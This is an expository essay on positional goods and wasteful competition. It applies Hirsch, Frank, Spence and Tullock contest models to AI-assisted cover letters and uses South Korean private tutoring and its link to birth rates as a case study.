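# When AI Cognitive Assistance Becomes a Positional Arms Race

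## Positional goods and why competition for them can waste resources

Some rewards, such as a job offer, depend on how a person ranks against others. Suppose ten people apply for one post, all ten use an AI model to write their cover letters, and every letter improves by the same amount. The employer ranks the letters in the same order as before and hires the same person. All ten have spent money on subscriptions or time on prompting and checking, and nobody's chances have improved.

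Each applicant for a job can have a good reason to pay for AI help even when the group gains nothing from it. Suppose ten applicants have equal chances at a job worth $10,000 more to each of them than their next-best option, so that each one's chance is worth $1,000 on average. The help costs $20. If one applicant alone buys it and it doubles her chance to one in five, she gains $1,000 on average for $20. Once all ten have it, every chance is back at one in ten and the group is $200 poorer. If she then gives it up, she saves $20, but if her chance drops to one in twenty, she loses $500 on average. So she keeps paying, and so do the other nine, although all of them would be better off if none did.

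A positional race is a competition in which each side spends more to improve its rank and the spending largely cancels out. AI assistance, meaning the use of AI to write, study, code or reason for a person or alongside them, is a recent way to compete in such a race. Most of the theory dates from the 1970s, when economists were thinking about suburbs, schooling and assembly lines.

The example rests on the strong assumption that the help is equal for everyone and changes only the letters. With help, an able applicant who writes badly might get her strengths across, in which case the employer hires a better person and the $200 is not wasted. Much of the disagreement about AI help is over which of these cases fits a particular market.

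### Hirsch and the limits of growth

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to explain why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. Growth supplies more of what better technology can produce, such as food and clothing. Once people have enough of these, they start to want a house in a quiet suburb, an unspoilt place to spend the summer or a senior job, which growth cannot provide for everyone who wants them. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd trying to watch something. One person who stands on tiptoe gets a better view, but the advantage disappears when the rest follow, as the title of Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) puts it. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review in The Harvard Crimson, sets the same scene at a circus, where the audience ends up with sore feet and the same view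 as before.

Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good," and scholars have since used the term in several ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes from a close reading of Hirsch's book that he meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some years and without a loss of quality. All economic goods are scarce in the sense that people want more of them than there is, but ordinary goods, unlike positional goods in Hirsch's sense, become easier to get as production improves.

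Supply might not grow for different reasons. A stretch of coast is scarce by nature, since nobody can make much more of it. People want it for the swimming and the view, which would be just as good if every other town had a beach too. A place in the top tenth of a class is scarce by arithmetic, because only a tenth of the students can be there however much teaching improves. Hirsch also described cases in between, where a good loses its quality through crowding, as an "undiscovered" resort does once enough tourists find it. Natural scarcity and crowding can sometimes be eased in the long run, since a government can build a second road or restore a landscape, but the scarcity of ranks cannot.

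Hirsch thought that when too many people want a positional good, it may become crowded or go to the highest bidders, as leisure land does. Or selection may become more demanding, which is the case most relevant to jobs and university places. As more people gain the qualifications that used to be enough, employers ask for more, and candidates spend extra years and money to reach posts that once took less schooling. In Tyssedal's illustration, three attractive jobs with many applicants go to the three best-qualified candidates, however good the fourth may be.

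Economists today mostly use the term in a slightly different sense, for a good whose value to its holder depends on how it compares with what others have. The two senses are connected because, as Tyssedal points out, people often compete for goods in fixed supply, such as top jobs, using goods like education, whose usefulness depends on having more of them than others do. In the opening example, the post is the prize in fixed supply and the cover letter is the positional good in the economists' sense. Tyssedal also corrects a common overstatement by noting that competition for a prize is strictly zero-sum (one person's gain is exactly another's loss) only if the supply is absolutely fixed. The supply of many prizes is merely hard to increase. For example, an employer with ten strong candidates may occasionally find the money for a second post.

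### Frank's arms race

Hirsch explained why people end up competing, and Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, examined how that competition affects the other things they could spend money and time on. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) begins with two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the smaller house. The second is between four weeks of vacation where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Most people choose the four weeks, even though others get more. Housing is therefore more positional than leisure.

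The argument depends on that difference, because an arms race requires comparison to matter more in one domain than in another. Frank illustrates this with two rival nations dividing their budgets between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than a rival is unpleasant, but a nation with fewer weapons may lose its independence, so each buys more weapons. Neither becomes safer, and both have less to live on. If the nations cared as much about relative consumption as about relative arms, there would be no race, because a country that bought another missile would lose as much by falling behind in living standards as it gained in military rank.

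Households face the same problem. A family that works longer hours to buy a bigger house gains rank in housing, where rank matters a lot, and gives up leisure, where it matters little. When other families do the same, the family loses its gain in rank but still works the longer hours. Frank concludes that people left to themselves will buy too much housing and take too little leisure, and more generally will choose too many positional goods and too few nonpositional ones. This spending also leaves less for public goods such as public education and medical research, which Frank lists among the things the money could have paid for.

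A positional externality is the harm that one person's improvement does to others by lowering their rank. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, gives the example of job interviews. If some candidates start wearing expensive custom-tailored suits, the other candidates' suits look worse, even though those suits haven't changed. A better-written cover letter, such as one improved with AI, likewise makes competing letters look worse.

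Families keep competing for housing, Frank argues, because good schools tend to be where houses are expensive. A middle-income family that spends less than its neighbors will probably send its children to a below-average school, and its restraint does nothing to slow the others down. An agreement among all the families would work, but Frank acknowledges in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such agreements are often impractical to negotiate. Similarly, ten applicants who don't know each other's names cannot agree to write their own letters, and if they could, each would have a reason to break the agreement. Frank therefore treats the problem as a kind of pollution and favors taxing it. He also insists that envy has little to do with positional races, which would continue without it because schools and employers would still reward people by rank.

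As evidence that such races occur, Frank points to the median size of new houses in the United States, which grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. That is more than twice the increase that standard theories predict from median income growth. He attributes this to a cascade in which the richest build larger houses, which changes what the people just below them consider adequate, and so on down the income scale. This is plausible, but cheaper credit or building methods could also explain the increase.

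Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional scarcity is real but argue that Frank overstates the waste, because various voluntary arrangements reduce it. Frank himself describes one such arrangement. He argues that people who care a lot about rank join firms where they can be near the top and accept lower pay than their output would justify, while lower-ranked colleagues get extra pay for accepting their position. The high-ranked workers thus compensate the low-ranked ones. The objection is weaker for the ten applicants, because they are strangers competing once and the winner pays the losers nothing.

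### Rat races and signals

Frank's households know what they are buying, but employers and universities cannot see how able a candidate is. Two papers from the 1970s address this problem, and people often confuse them.

*The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) describes a workplace with several assembly lines that run at different speeds. The employer can observe the speed of a line but not the ability of each worker on it, so everyone on a line earns the average of what its workers produce. On a slow line, an able worker in effect shares her output with weaker colleagues. A faster line is more tiring for everyone, but weaker workers find it hardest and avoid it. The able worker moves there to be among her equals, and works faster than she would choose to if the employer could observe her ability. The extra speed produces more goods, but not enough to make up for the strain.

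*The Rat Race Revisited* (van Boxtel, 2023) offers one reason such races may intensify. In its model, a worker's contract reveals to outsiders that the worker has passed a demanding test, so rival firms can bid for that worker without paying for their own test. Their bids push up wages, and firms respond with still more demanding conditions.

A signal, in this literature, is a costly action, such as taking a degree or tailoring a letter, from which others infer ability. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) distinguishes signals, which applicants can change, from fixed characteristics such as age, which it calls indices. In its main example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value and more able workers produce 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but a unit of it costs the less able 1 and the more able, who find studying easier, only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays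 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of education and 1 to everyone else. More able workers get the education because they spend 0.6 to gain 1, while less able workers don't because they would have to spend 1.2 for the same gain. This confirms the employer's belief that educated workers produce more, so the arrangement persists.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups equally well, but a higher one costs the able workers more. Signaling can also leave everyone worse off. If a quarter of the workers are less able, an employer with no signal would pay everyone the average, 1.75. With the signal, the less able get 1, and the more able get 2 minus the 0.6 they spent, or 1.4. An able worker who opts out alone gets only 1, so she is better off signaling.

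The example works only because education costs the able less. Spence calls this the critical assumption, and it is the part of the theory most relevant to AI. Suppose a tool lets the less able complete the coursework at the same cost as the able, one half per unit. Then, at any level the employer might require, education is worthwhile for both groups or for neither, and the employer can no longer tell them apart. This loss of signal value occurs when a signal becomes so easy to acquire that it no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones.

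Akerlof and Spence both start from hidden ability, but they describe different losses. Akerlof's workers exert too much effort. If all the assembly lines slowed down somewhat, the workers as a group would lose some output but gain more from the reduced strain. Spence's workers bear costs to signal their ability, and if they stopped, employers would know less about them. In Spence's simple example, losing this information doesn't reduce total output, because each worker produces the same amount in any job. In most real labor markets it would, because people of different abilities do better in different jobs. The main benefit a costly signal can provide is sorting, which means matching people to jobs or places according to ability. AI could therefore save applicants a great deal of effort and still do damage if employers end up choosing more or less at random.

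### Do people care about rank?

The ten applicants end up in a race even if none of them cares about rank, because the employer ranks them anyway. But Frank's wider claims about housing and leisure depend partly on what people want, so it matters how good the evidence about those preferences is.

The best-known survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's *Is More Always Better?* (1998), asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, the respondent earned either $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. About half chose the lower income and higher rank, giving up half their purchasing power. Concern about rank was strongest for attractiveness and a supervisor's praise, and weakest for vacation time. The results are limited because the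 choices were hypothetical and people at one elite university may be unusually competitive. Respondents may also have doubted that prices would be the same, since a person whose neighbors all earn twice as much might reasonably expect to be outbid for a house.

A study using a random sample of Swedes partly answers the worry about the sample. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that income and cars were highly positional while leisure and car safety were not, which matches the Harvard pattern. Their study is one of four articles with data on positionality that the economist Robin Hanson reported in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. If leisure is what people compare least, it is also what they will give up most readily in a race, and time is a large part of what students and job applicants put into competing.

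*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) studied reported happiness rather than hypothetical choices. Luttmer used a national American survey that interviewed about 10,000 people in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and matched the respondents to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbors earned more were less happy. A rise in neighbors' earnings was associated with about as large a fall in happiness as an equal drop in the person's own income. Because the survey followed the same people over time, Luttmer could show that the result did not come from unhappy people choosing to live in rich areas.

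Luttmer's "neighbors", however, were all the residents of areas with at least 100,000 people, not just those living close by. Richer neighbors also affect a person in several ways: they pay for better public services, push up the cost of living, and may raise hopes of future income. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) separates these effects using Gallup data on Americans' well-being. Higher incomes in a person's own ZIP code were associated with greater well-being, and higher incomes across the wider metropolitan area with less. The metropolitan result is consistent with Luttmer's finding, but the ZIP code result is hard to reconcile with Frank's view that the most local comparisons hurt most.

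Some evidence also comes from behavior. Frank cites a finding by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite that women were 16 to 25 percent more likely to look for paid work if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband. Together, the studies make it hard to believe that people care only about what they have in absolute terms. But they do not reliably measure the size of the effect, and they are a weak basis for estimating how much any particular race wastes.

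### What to ask of each case

Whether a given use of AI is a wasteful race depends on facts that theory cannot supply. Three questions bring most of them out.

The easier it is to increase the prize, the less of the competitors' spending cancels out. A single vacancy and the number of places on a medical course in a given year are both fixed. The number of jobs in an industry can grow, because if AI makes workers more productive, firms may hire more of them.

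How much a competition for rank wastes depends partly on whether the effort produces anything else. Akerlof's faster assembly line makes some extra goods, and a student who studies harder may know more even if everyone else studied harder too. Education in Spence's example produces only a ranking. Most real-world effort produces some mix of useful output and rank, and AI can shift that mix either way, since the same tool can teach a student algebra or do her homework for her.

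Competitors spend money and time on the race, and those who cannot afford the AI, or prefer not to use it, fall behind. Employers, reviewers and examiners spend time and money judging what people submit. Not everyone gains when a race ends. Hopkins's *Cardinal Sins?* models a competition for status in which the best policy for society as a whole can leave the rich worse off than the race did, because it makes them pay for the harm they do to those below them. In Spence's example, when three-quarters of the workers are less able, the average wage without a signal is 1.25. The able workers were earning 1.4 after paying for their education, so they lose when the signal stops working, while the less able, who were earning 1, gain.

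## What happens to a contest when AI makes effort cheaper

The ten applicants in the opening example either bought AI help or did without it. In practice people also choose how much to do, such as how many drafts to write, and AI reduces the time or money each draft takes. Whether they write the same number of drafts and keep the savings depends on how their rivals respond. Economists study these responses with models of contests, in which people put in effort to raise their chance of winning a fixed prize.

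The numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative. They show how the models work and do not describe any real market.

### Ten equal rivals

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study people spending money to win favors from governments. Suppose n equally able rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. A rival's chance of winning equals her share of all the effort, so someone who supplies a tenth of it has one chance in ten. If she supplies x units and the others together supply Y, her expected gain is

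V × x/(x + Y) − c × x.

She keeps adding effort until one more unit raises her expected winnings by no more than it costs. One more unit is worth VY/(x + Y)², so she stops where this equals c. Because the rivals are alike, they all supply the same amount, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/(n²c).

Multiplying each rival's effort by the cost of a unit and the number of rivals gives their total spending, (n − 1)V/n, which does not depend on c. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives this as a special case of a more general result.

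Suppose ten rivals compete for a $10,000 prize, and a unit of effort costs $10 at first. Each rival supplies 90 units for $900, so the ten together spend $9,000. Each has one chance in ten of winning, worth $1,000, and so comes out $100 ahead on average. Now AI halves the cost of a unit to $5. If everyone stayed at 90 units, one more unit would be worth $10 to whoever supplied it and would cost only $5, so everyone does more, until each supplies 180 units. The ten again spend $9,000 and each still has one chance in ten, so competition has used up the whole saving.

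Since everyone pays the same price per unit of effort, a contestant who supplies a tenth as much effort as a rival also spends a tenth as much money. Halving the price therefore does not change the contest when effort is measured in dollars.

As in the opening example, each rival still has a strong reason to use the AI. Corchón's formula for rivals with different costs implies that if only one of the ten has the $5 cost, she wins 53 percent of the time and gains about $2,770 on average. If the other nine have it and she does not, her best choice is to give up, because even her first unit of effort would be worth less than the $10 it cost. She would therefore pay up to $100 for access, and so would everyone else. A firm selling the AI could take nearly everything the ten gained from competing, although the AI has not made them better off as a group.

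Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, reaches a similar result for research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programs. When AI makes all of them equally more productive and the number of places stays fixed, admissions committees see more strong applications. Each strong application is then less likely to win a place, and the assistants can end up worse off.

Spending stays the same only if AI cuts the cost of every unit of effort in the same proportion. People tire, so a fifth draft usually costs a writer more than the first. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives a formula for this case. If cost rises with the square of effort, the ten rivals spend only $4,500. An AI tool does not tire, and if it makes the fifth draft cost the same as the first, their spending doubles to $9,000. But if AI makes all the entries look alike, so that extra effort sways the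 judge less, rivals will spend less. If effort no longer sways the judge at all, the contest becomes a lottery and nobody has a reason to spend anything.

### Whether the extra effort is worth having

In the example, effort only helps to decide who gets the prize, but real effort may also benefit someone, and somebody has to judge it. Let s be the value to society of one more unit of effort, such as what a student learns from an extra essay. Let k be the evaluation cost of that unit, meaning the time and money employers, reviewers or examiners spend judging it. When the cost of a unit of effort falls from $10 to $5, the rivals spend the same amount as before, but their total effort rises from 900 units to 1,800, so welfare changes by 900 × (s − k). If an extra unit is worth $1 to society and costs $4 to judge, society loses $2,700. If it is worth $4 and costs $1 to judge, society gains $2,700.

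AI may also change s and k. A student who has AI write the extra essay probably learns less from it, which lowers s. An employer who reads applications with AI may spend less to judge each one, which lowers k. So the same fall in the cost of effort could be good for a mathematics competition and bad for a job opening. Corchón similarly argues that a planner who cared about welfare would stop many contests that produce nothing, such as a fight over a monopoly right, but might subsidize a contest that produces useful research.

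### Limiting effort

Suppose the organizer limits each rival to 90 units, as some research funders limit the number of applications from one person. At $5 a unit, every rival puts in all 90, since without the limit each would put in 180. Each spends $450, so the ten together spend $4,500, half as much as before, and each still has one chance in ten of winning. The rivals keep the entire saving from AI, and the judges have no more to read than they did before AI.

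The limit also prevents 900 units of effort that might have been useful. Each would have cost $5 to supply, so the limit is a mistake only if an extra unit is worth at least $5 more to society than it costs to judge.

A limit on each person works much less well when anyone can enter. In Corchón's account of entry, people join a contest until it pays no better than their alternatives. Suppose they could earn $100 elsewhere. Without the limit, each of the ten comes out $100 ahead, so nobody else has a reason to join. With it, each comes out $550 ahead, and newcomers join until 18 people are competing. Together they spend $8,100 and send in 1,620 units for someone to judge, so most of the saving is gone. A tighter limit would only draw in more people, so an organizer who wants to keep the saving has to restrict entry as well.

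### When AI closes the gap between rivals

Now suppose the two rivals differ in ability, so that a unit of effort costs one $1 and the other $3. The prize is again $10,000. By Corchón's formula, the stronger rival wins three times in four. Each spends $1,875, for a total of $3,750, or 37.5 percent of the prize. The weaker rival puts in less effort because it is expensive for her, which allows the stronger one to put in less too.

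If AI lowers the weaker rival's cost to $1 per unit of effort and does nothing for the stronger one, each wins half the time and spends $2,500. Closing the gap raises their total spending by a third, to 50 percent of the prize. Their total effort doubles from 2,500 units to 5,000, so the judges have twice as much to read. The weaker rival's average gain rises from $625 to $2,500, while the stronger rival's falls from $5,625 to $2,500. AI that helped the stronger rival more would lower total spending and make her even more likely to win.

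This kind of levelling seems likely in at least some markets. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) cites a finding by Abbas Nejad and colleagues that cover letters improved most among weaker applicants. Whether an employer should mind depends on what the gap between the rivals measured. If the stronger rival is better at the job, the contest used to pick the better person three times in four and now does no better than a coin toss. But if she only writes more easily because the other is working in a second language, the old contest rewarded the wrong skill, and the extra $1,250 of spending makes the result fairer.

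*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest with two kinds of effort. Creative effort is more productive for abler contestants. Mechanistic effort is routine work that is equally productive for everyone, and AI makes it more productive. Judges see only overall performance. While AI is weak, contestants still rely partly on creative effort, and the abler ones perform better. Once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on routine work and performance no longer reveals ability. Competition also leads weaker contestants, but not the strongest, to do more routine work than they would without rivals.

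The evidence for this model comes from nearly 1,500 code submissions to Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to count the creative and routine techniques in each. Stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones did, but about the same number of routine techniques. The competitions took place before ChatGPT's release, so they can support only the part of the model in which AI is weak.

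### Letters that have to get better to mean the same

In Spence's signaling model, effort also gives the employer information. Suppose an employer pays $40 more for a short job to applicants who seem able, and each unit of quality in a cover letter costs able applicants $10 and less able applicants $20. A letter of quality 2 separates the two groups, because a less able applicant would spend the full $40 to write one and gain nothing, while an able applicant would come out $20 ahead.

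Now AI cuts the cost of each unit of quality to $1 for able applicants and $2 for less able ones. A less able applicant can produce a letter of quality 2 for $4, so a letter of that quality no longer distinguishes anyone. Able applicants have to reach quality 20, which would cost the less able $40, as quality 2 did before. The able spend $20 to reach it, the same as before. The letters are ten times better by this measure, but the employer learns the same thing from them and nobody has saved any money.

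Suppose instead that letters cannot exceed quality 10, because of a word limit or because there is only so much to say. A less able applicant can match the best possible letter for $20 and gain $40, so she does, and the employer can no longer tell the applicants apart by their letters. Limiting effort saved the ten equal rivals money and removed no useful information, because the judge had nothing to learn about them. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates how much less meritocratic hiring on Freelancer.com becomes when employers lose the information in letters.

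Like Spence's workers, the applicants may be better off without the signal, but they may be sorted less accurately. Frankel and Kartik weigh the effort of signaling against the value of the information, and find that separating people is worth the effort when their abilities differ enough, or when signaling takes much less effort for able people than for others.

The able applicants in the example spent half of their $40 gain on proving themselves both before and after AI. Frankel and Kartik show that, in a wide class of models, this share stays the same when a signal becomes proportionally easier or harder for everyone. In their simplest case the share is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived ability and σ measures how steeply the cost of signaling falls with actual ability. If both equal 1, people waste half the gain. If σ drops to one half, because ability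 now gives less of a cost advantage, they waste two-thirds. More rivals or fewer prizes also increase the waste. In one version with n contestants and a single prize, the share is (n − 1)/n, as in Tullock's contest.

AI that narrows the cost gap can therefore leave able applicants worse off even if the signal still reveals ability. If it had cut the costs in the example to $1 and $1.25, able applicants would have needed quality 32 and kept only $8 of their $40. Vaccari proves that AI can lower welfare in this way while employers still identify ability perfectly. Competition between firms selling the same AI tool can increase the waste by lowering the price of imitation. Able applicants then have to do still more to stand out, and the market can use more resources than it would if one firm sold the tool at a higher price.

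In Vaccari's model, applicants can also offer evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Suppose a trial costs able applicants $10 in effort and less able applicants $30. The letter then has to cost the less able only another $10, which it does at quality 5, below the limit of 10. The employer can again tell the two groups apart, and able applicants spend $15 in total instead of $20. But the employer has to run the trials, which may cost more than the information is worth.

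### What the models leave out

Tullock's formula gives implausible results when effort is nearly free. At one cent a unit, each of the ten rivals would supply 90,000 units, more than any applicant would write or any employer would read. People would run out of time or things to add long before that, so they may keep some of the saving from cheaper effort. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will bring the cost of effort in research funding contests close to zero. It leaves for future work how to design a contest in which AI replaces effort or makes it more effective.

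The models also treat the prize as fixed, although an employer may be able to add a second post. They leave out what contestants learn from the effort unless someone adds it as a value like s, and that learning is hard to measure. They also assume that contestants know their rivals' effort costs, or at least the range of possible costs, and calculate correctly. In laboratory contests, people often spend more than the theory predicts, so even an estimate that 90 percent of the prize is wasted may be too low.

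## Private tutoring in South Korea and China

Applying the contest models requires figures for what people spend, how they respond to rivals and what they learn from the extra effort. Private tutoring in South Korea is probably the best-measured competition of this kind in education. The government surveys families' spending every year, and changes in the legal opening hours of tutoring academies have let economists test whether one family's spending affects another's. The competition also began long before AI. In 1980 the government was worried enough about it to ban private tutoring, although the Constitutional Court later struck down the ban.

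### What Korean families spend

Most Korean children attend public schools. After school, many go to a hagwon, a private academy that teaches subjects such as mathematics and English, and some stay until 10 p.m. or later. Others have a tutor at home. Much of this tutoring prepares them for university admission, which depends on a national entrance exam and school grades.

University places in general are not scarce in South Korea. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, report that 69 percent of Koreans aged 25 to 34 had completed higher education in 2021. They suggest that the scarce places may be those at elite universities. The number of elite places is nearly fixed, so they are positional goods in Hirsch's sense.

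김 (2026) reports the latest official figures in the Korean Financial News article *사교육비 1조7000억 줄었다는데…우리 집만 늘었나?*. In 2025 about 76 percent of South Korean school pupils had paid tutoring, and their families spent 27.5 trillion won (roughly $20 billion) on it. Spending per tutored pupil averaged 604,000 won a month (more than $430), the highest since the series began in 2017. Among pupils from households earning at least 8 million won a month, 23.2 percent had tutoring that cost a million won a month or more, compared with 1.4 percent of pupils from households earning less than 3 million.

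Participation is higher still in Seoul. In a September 2026 survey by the city's education office, about 94 percent of pupils from the fourth grade to the first year of middle school had tutoring. The figure for the final year of high school was 56 percent, but 김 (2026), in *서울 고3 절반은 학원도 안간다고?*, points out that just 213 pupils in that year answered, at a time when many were busy with the exam. More than eight in ten Seoul parents who pay for tutoring find the cost stressful, according to 이데일리's *서울 학부모 10명 중 8명은 “사교육비 부담* (2026), yet fewer than 5 percent plan to spend less. This would be expected in a positional race, but also if parents simply thought the lessons were worth the money.

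Some of the spending has little to do with rank. Classes for the youngest pupils end around 1 p.m., and The Korea Times' *Would longer school days keep kids out of private academies?* (2026) cites a government survey in which 46 percent of dual-income households and 11 percent of single-income households relied on academies purely for childcare.

Two recent reports seem to disagree about whether spending is rising. The official school survey shows that total spending fell 5.7 percent in 2025, or about 1.7 trillion won. The number of pupils fell by about 2 percent and the share with tutoring fell from 80 to 76 percent, while spending per tutored pupil rose by 2 percent, which inflation could explain. The Korea Daily's *private education spending* (2026) reports a 7.1 percent rise from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. That figure is an average per household among couples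 with unmarried children, and includes spending on infants and on people retaking the entrance exam.

Both reports can be right, because they cover different years. In the household data, spending barely changed from the spring of 2025 to the spring of 2026, and then rose by 5.2 percent in the second quarter and 7.1 percent in the third. A fall in the number of pupils also lowers the national total without lowering the average per household. Most likely, total spending on schoolchildren fell in 2025 and began to rebound in 2026, when these households' disposable income was falling. The school survey for 2025 came out in March 2026, so a proper comparison is probably a few months away.

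### Do families respond to one another?

If rich and poor families in the same province both spend more on tutoring, one group may be copying the other, or both may be reacting to something else, such as a harder exam. Kim and colleagues separate these explanations by looking at closing times. Provinces set when tutoring academies must stop teaching, and between 2011 and 2013 nine of the 16 provinces and major cities moved that time earlier for middle-school pupils, to 10 or 11 p.m. Late classes mostly attract richer families, and only about 15 percent of students attended academies at 10 p.m. or later. Earlier closing should therefore reduce rich families' spending directly, and poorer families' spending only if they react to the rich.

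Kim and colleagues find that closing tutoring centers at 10 p.m. instead of midnight reduced tutoring spending per pupil among the richest 15 percent of families by about 9 to 14 percent. They estimate that when these families spend 10 percent less, families in the poorer half reduce the share of their household spending that goes to tutoring by about half a percentage point. That share is about 6 percent, so the cut is roughly a twelfth.

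The estimate is fragile because many provinces changed their rules at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from other events that year. After accounting for nationwide changes from year to year, the effect is similar in size but no longer statistically significant. The paper also finds no significant difference in spending by the poorer half between provinces that changed their rules and provinces that did not. This supports the assumption that closing times did not affect poorer families directly. But if those families were following the rich, their spending should have fallen by several percent, and it is unclear whether the survey is precise enough to detect that.

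Other evidence is consistent with the main estimate. Kim and colleagues cite studies from Korea and China that use the random assignment of pupils to classes and find that parents invest more in their children when classmates' parents do. 이데일리's *경쟁 뒤처질까 불안한 부모들…천정부지 사교육비 낳았다* (2026) reports a Korean state research institute's finding that parents who feel more competitive pressure buy more expensive tutoring, not more hours of it.

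### A model of tutoring and birth rates

Kim and colleagues use their estimate in a model of how parents decide how many children to have and how much to spend on educating each one. Parents care about their children's human capital, meaning the skills that will determine their wages, and compare it with that of other people's children. If a family has n children with human capital h, the parents' satisfaction from them is

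φ(n) × log(h − χH).

Here φ(n) rises with the number of children, H is the average human capital of the top 15 percent of children, and χ measures how much parents care about the comparison. Kim and colleagues set χ at 0.078, which reproduces a spillover near the low end of their estimates.

The comparison puts the most pressure on parents whose children have the least human capital. If H is 5, for example, one more unit of human capital is worth 24 percent more to the parents of a child at 2 than it would be if χ were zero, and 8 percent more to the parents of a child at 5. When rich parents spend more, H rises, which gives all other parents another reason to spend. Each child then costs more, so some parents have fewer children or none.

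The model matches data on Korean women born between 1970 and 1975, who had an average of about 1.9 children. When Kim and colleagues remove the comparison by setting χ to zero, the average rises 28 percent, from 1.92 to 2.45. Childlessness in the poorest fifth of families falls from 5.2 percent to 0.2 percent. These families' education spending per child falls from 13.6 to 5 percent of income, while in the richest fifth it falls from 10.2 to 6.3 percent.

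The estimate in The Korea Times' *Korea's birthrate could have been 28% higher without private education competition* (2026) is based on women who had already finished having children, although the headline could suggest that it applies to births today. Korea's fertility rate has since dropped, to 0.72 births per woman in 2023, and the model was not meant to explain that drop.

Kim and colleagues also look for the policy that would be best for the current generation of parents. The policy they find combines a 21.6 percent corrective tax on education spending with a payment of about $61 a month for each child until age 18. Births would rise by 11 percent and education spending would fall by 39 percent. Parents would gain the equivalent of 1.2 percent more consumption over their lifetimes. Later generations would be worse off because they would receive less education and earn less.

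The loss to later generations follows from the assumption that tutoring teaches something. If much of what academies teach is exam technique, cutting back would harm later generations less, and the case for the tax would be stronger. Another assumption is that only parents care about the comparison. Kim and colleagues point out that if children also cared about their own rank, a policy that benefited every generation should be possible.

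The results also depend on why parents care about rank. In a second version of the model, they care about the chance of a university place, which falls when other children do better. The best tax is then higher, at 36.3 percent, but taxing education hardly affects births. A 20 percent tax raises births by 4.8 percent in the first version and lowers them by 1 percent in the second. The data do not show which version is right. Because χ is based on the closing-time estimate, the 28 percent figure is no more certain than that estimate.

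The calculation of the "best" policy counts only the first generation's welfare, and it gives richer parents more weight so that the policy corrects the race without also redistributing income.

### Comparisons outside Korea

Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, ask whether the same mechanism operates in other rich countries. They begin with a simpler model in which all parents are alike and spend time, not money, on their children's education. Let m be the weight parents put on the number of children, q the weight they put on each child's education, and λ the share of their time that a child takes up regardless. The time they spend educating each child is

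x = λq / ((1 − χ)m − q),

and the number of children is

n = (m − q/(1 − χ)) / (λ(1 + m)).

Suppose m is 1, q is 0.4 and λ is 0.15. Without comparison, parents spend 10 percent of their time educating each child and have two children. If χ is 0.2, they spend 15 percent of their time on each and have 1.67 children on average. They devote half their time to their children in both cases, but comparison shifts some of that time from having children to educating them. No child gains rank, because every child gets the same extra help. A 25 percent tax on education time, paid back as a fixed sum per child, would restore the original choices. Mahler and colleagues acknowledge that parents' time is hard to tax, but the same reasoning applies to money spent on academies.

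Mahler and colleagues' evidence from other countries is correlational, and they call it suggestive. Across high-income countries, fertility is lower where more parents worry about giving their children a good education. Countries where pupils had more lessons outside school in 2012 did not have lower fertility, but their fertility fell more over the following decade. In the United States, birth rates are lower in counties where poorer people have more well-off friends on Facebook, and in states where competition for college is stronger. The county comparison adjusts for income, employment and population, but places with many friendships across classes may differ in other ways that affect births, such as women's education.

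The extension also includes a model of admissions in which extra preparation is pure waste. A university wants the most able applicants but sees only the sum of ability and preparation. Parents of children near or above the cutoff pay for preparation, and the same children get in as if no one had paid. A ban would save parents this money without changing who gets in. But if some families could evade the ban, the university would no longer admit the same children.

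### Closing times and bans

The rules on closing times reduced spending by rich families with children in middle school, but did much less to restrict academies for older pupils, who are closest to the exam. In 2018, nine of the 16 provinces and major cities still let academies teach high-school pupils until midnight. Limiting hours also does not stop parents from paying more for each hour, which is how Korean parents under pressure seem to respond. Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi subtitled their earlier study of the rules *Lessons from Another Failure*.

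Kim and colleagues measure spending, so their results do not show whether families bought fewer lessons or cheaper ones. The results also do not show how much illegal late-night teaching took place, and families may not report such lessons in a government survey.

China went further in 2021 with its "double reduction" policy, which essentially banned for-profit tutoring companies and stopped primary and junior high schools from ranking their pupils. Mahler and colleagues warn that such bans may push tutoring into an underground market that only rich families can afford, although they do not estimate how much this happened in China.

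A ban could save money and still make access less equal. Suppose it triples the cost of tutoring for one family, while an otherwise equal rival knows a teacher who will come to the house for the old price. In the contest models, the two families then spend a quarter less in total than they did as equals, so the ban would look successful if judged by spending alone, but the better-connected family wins three times in four.

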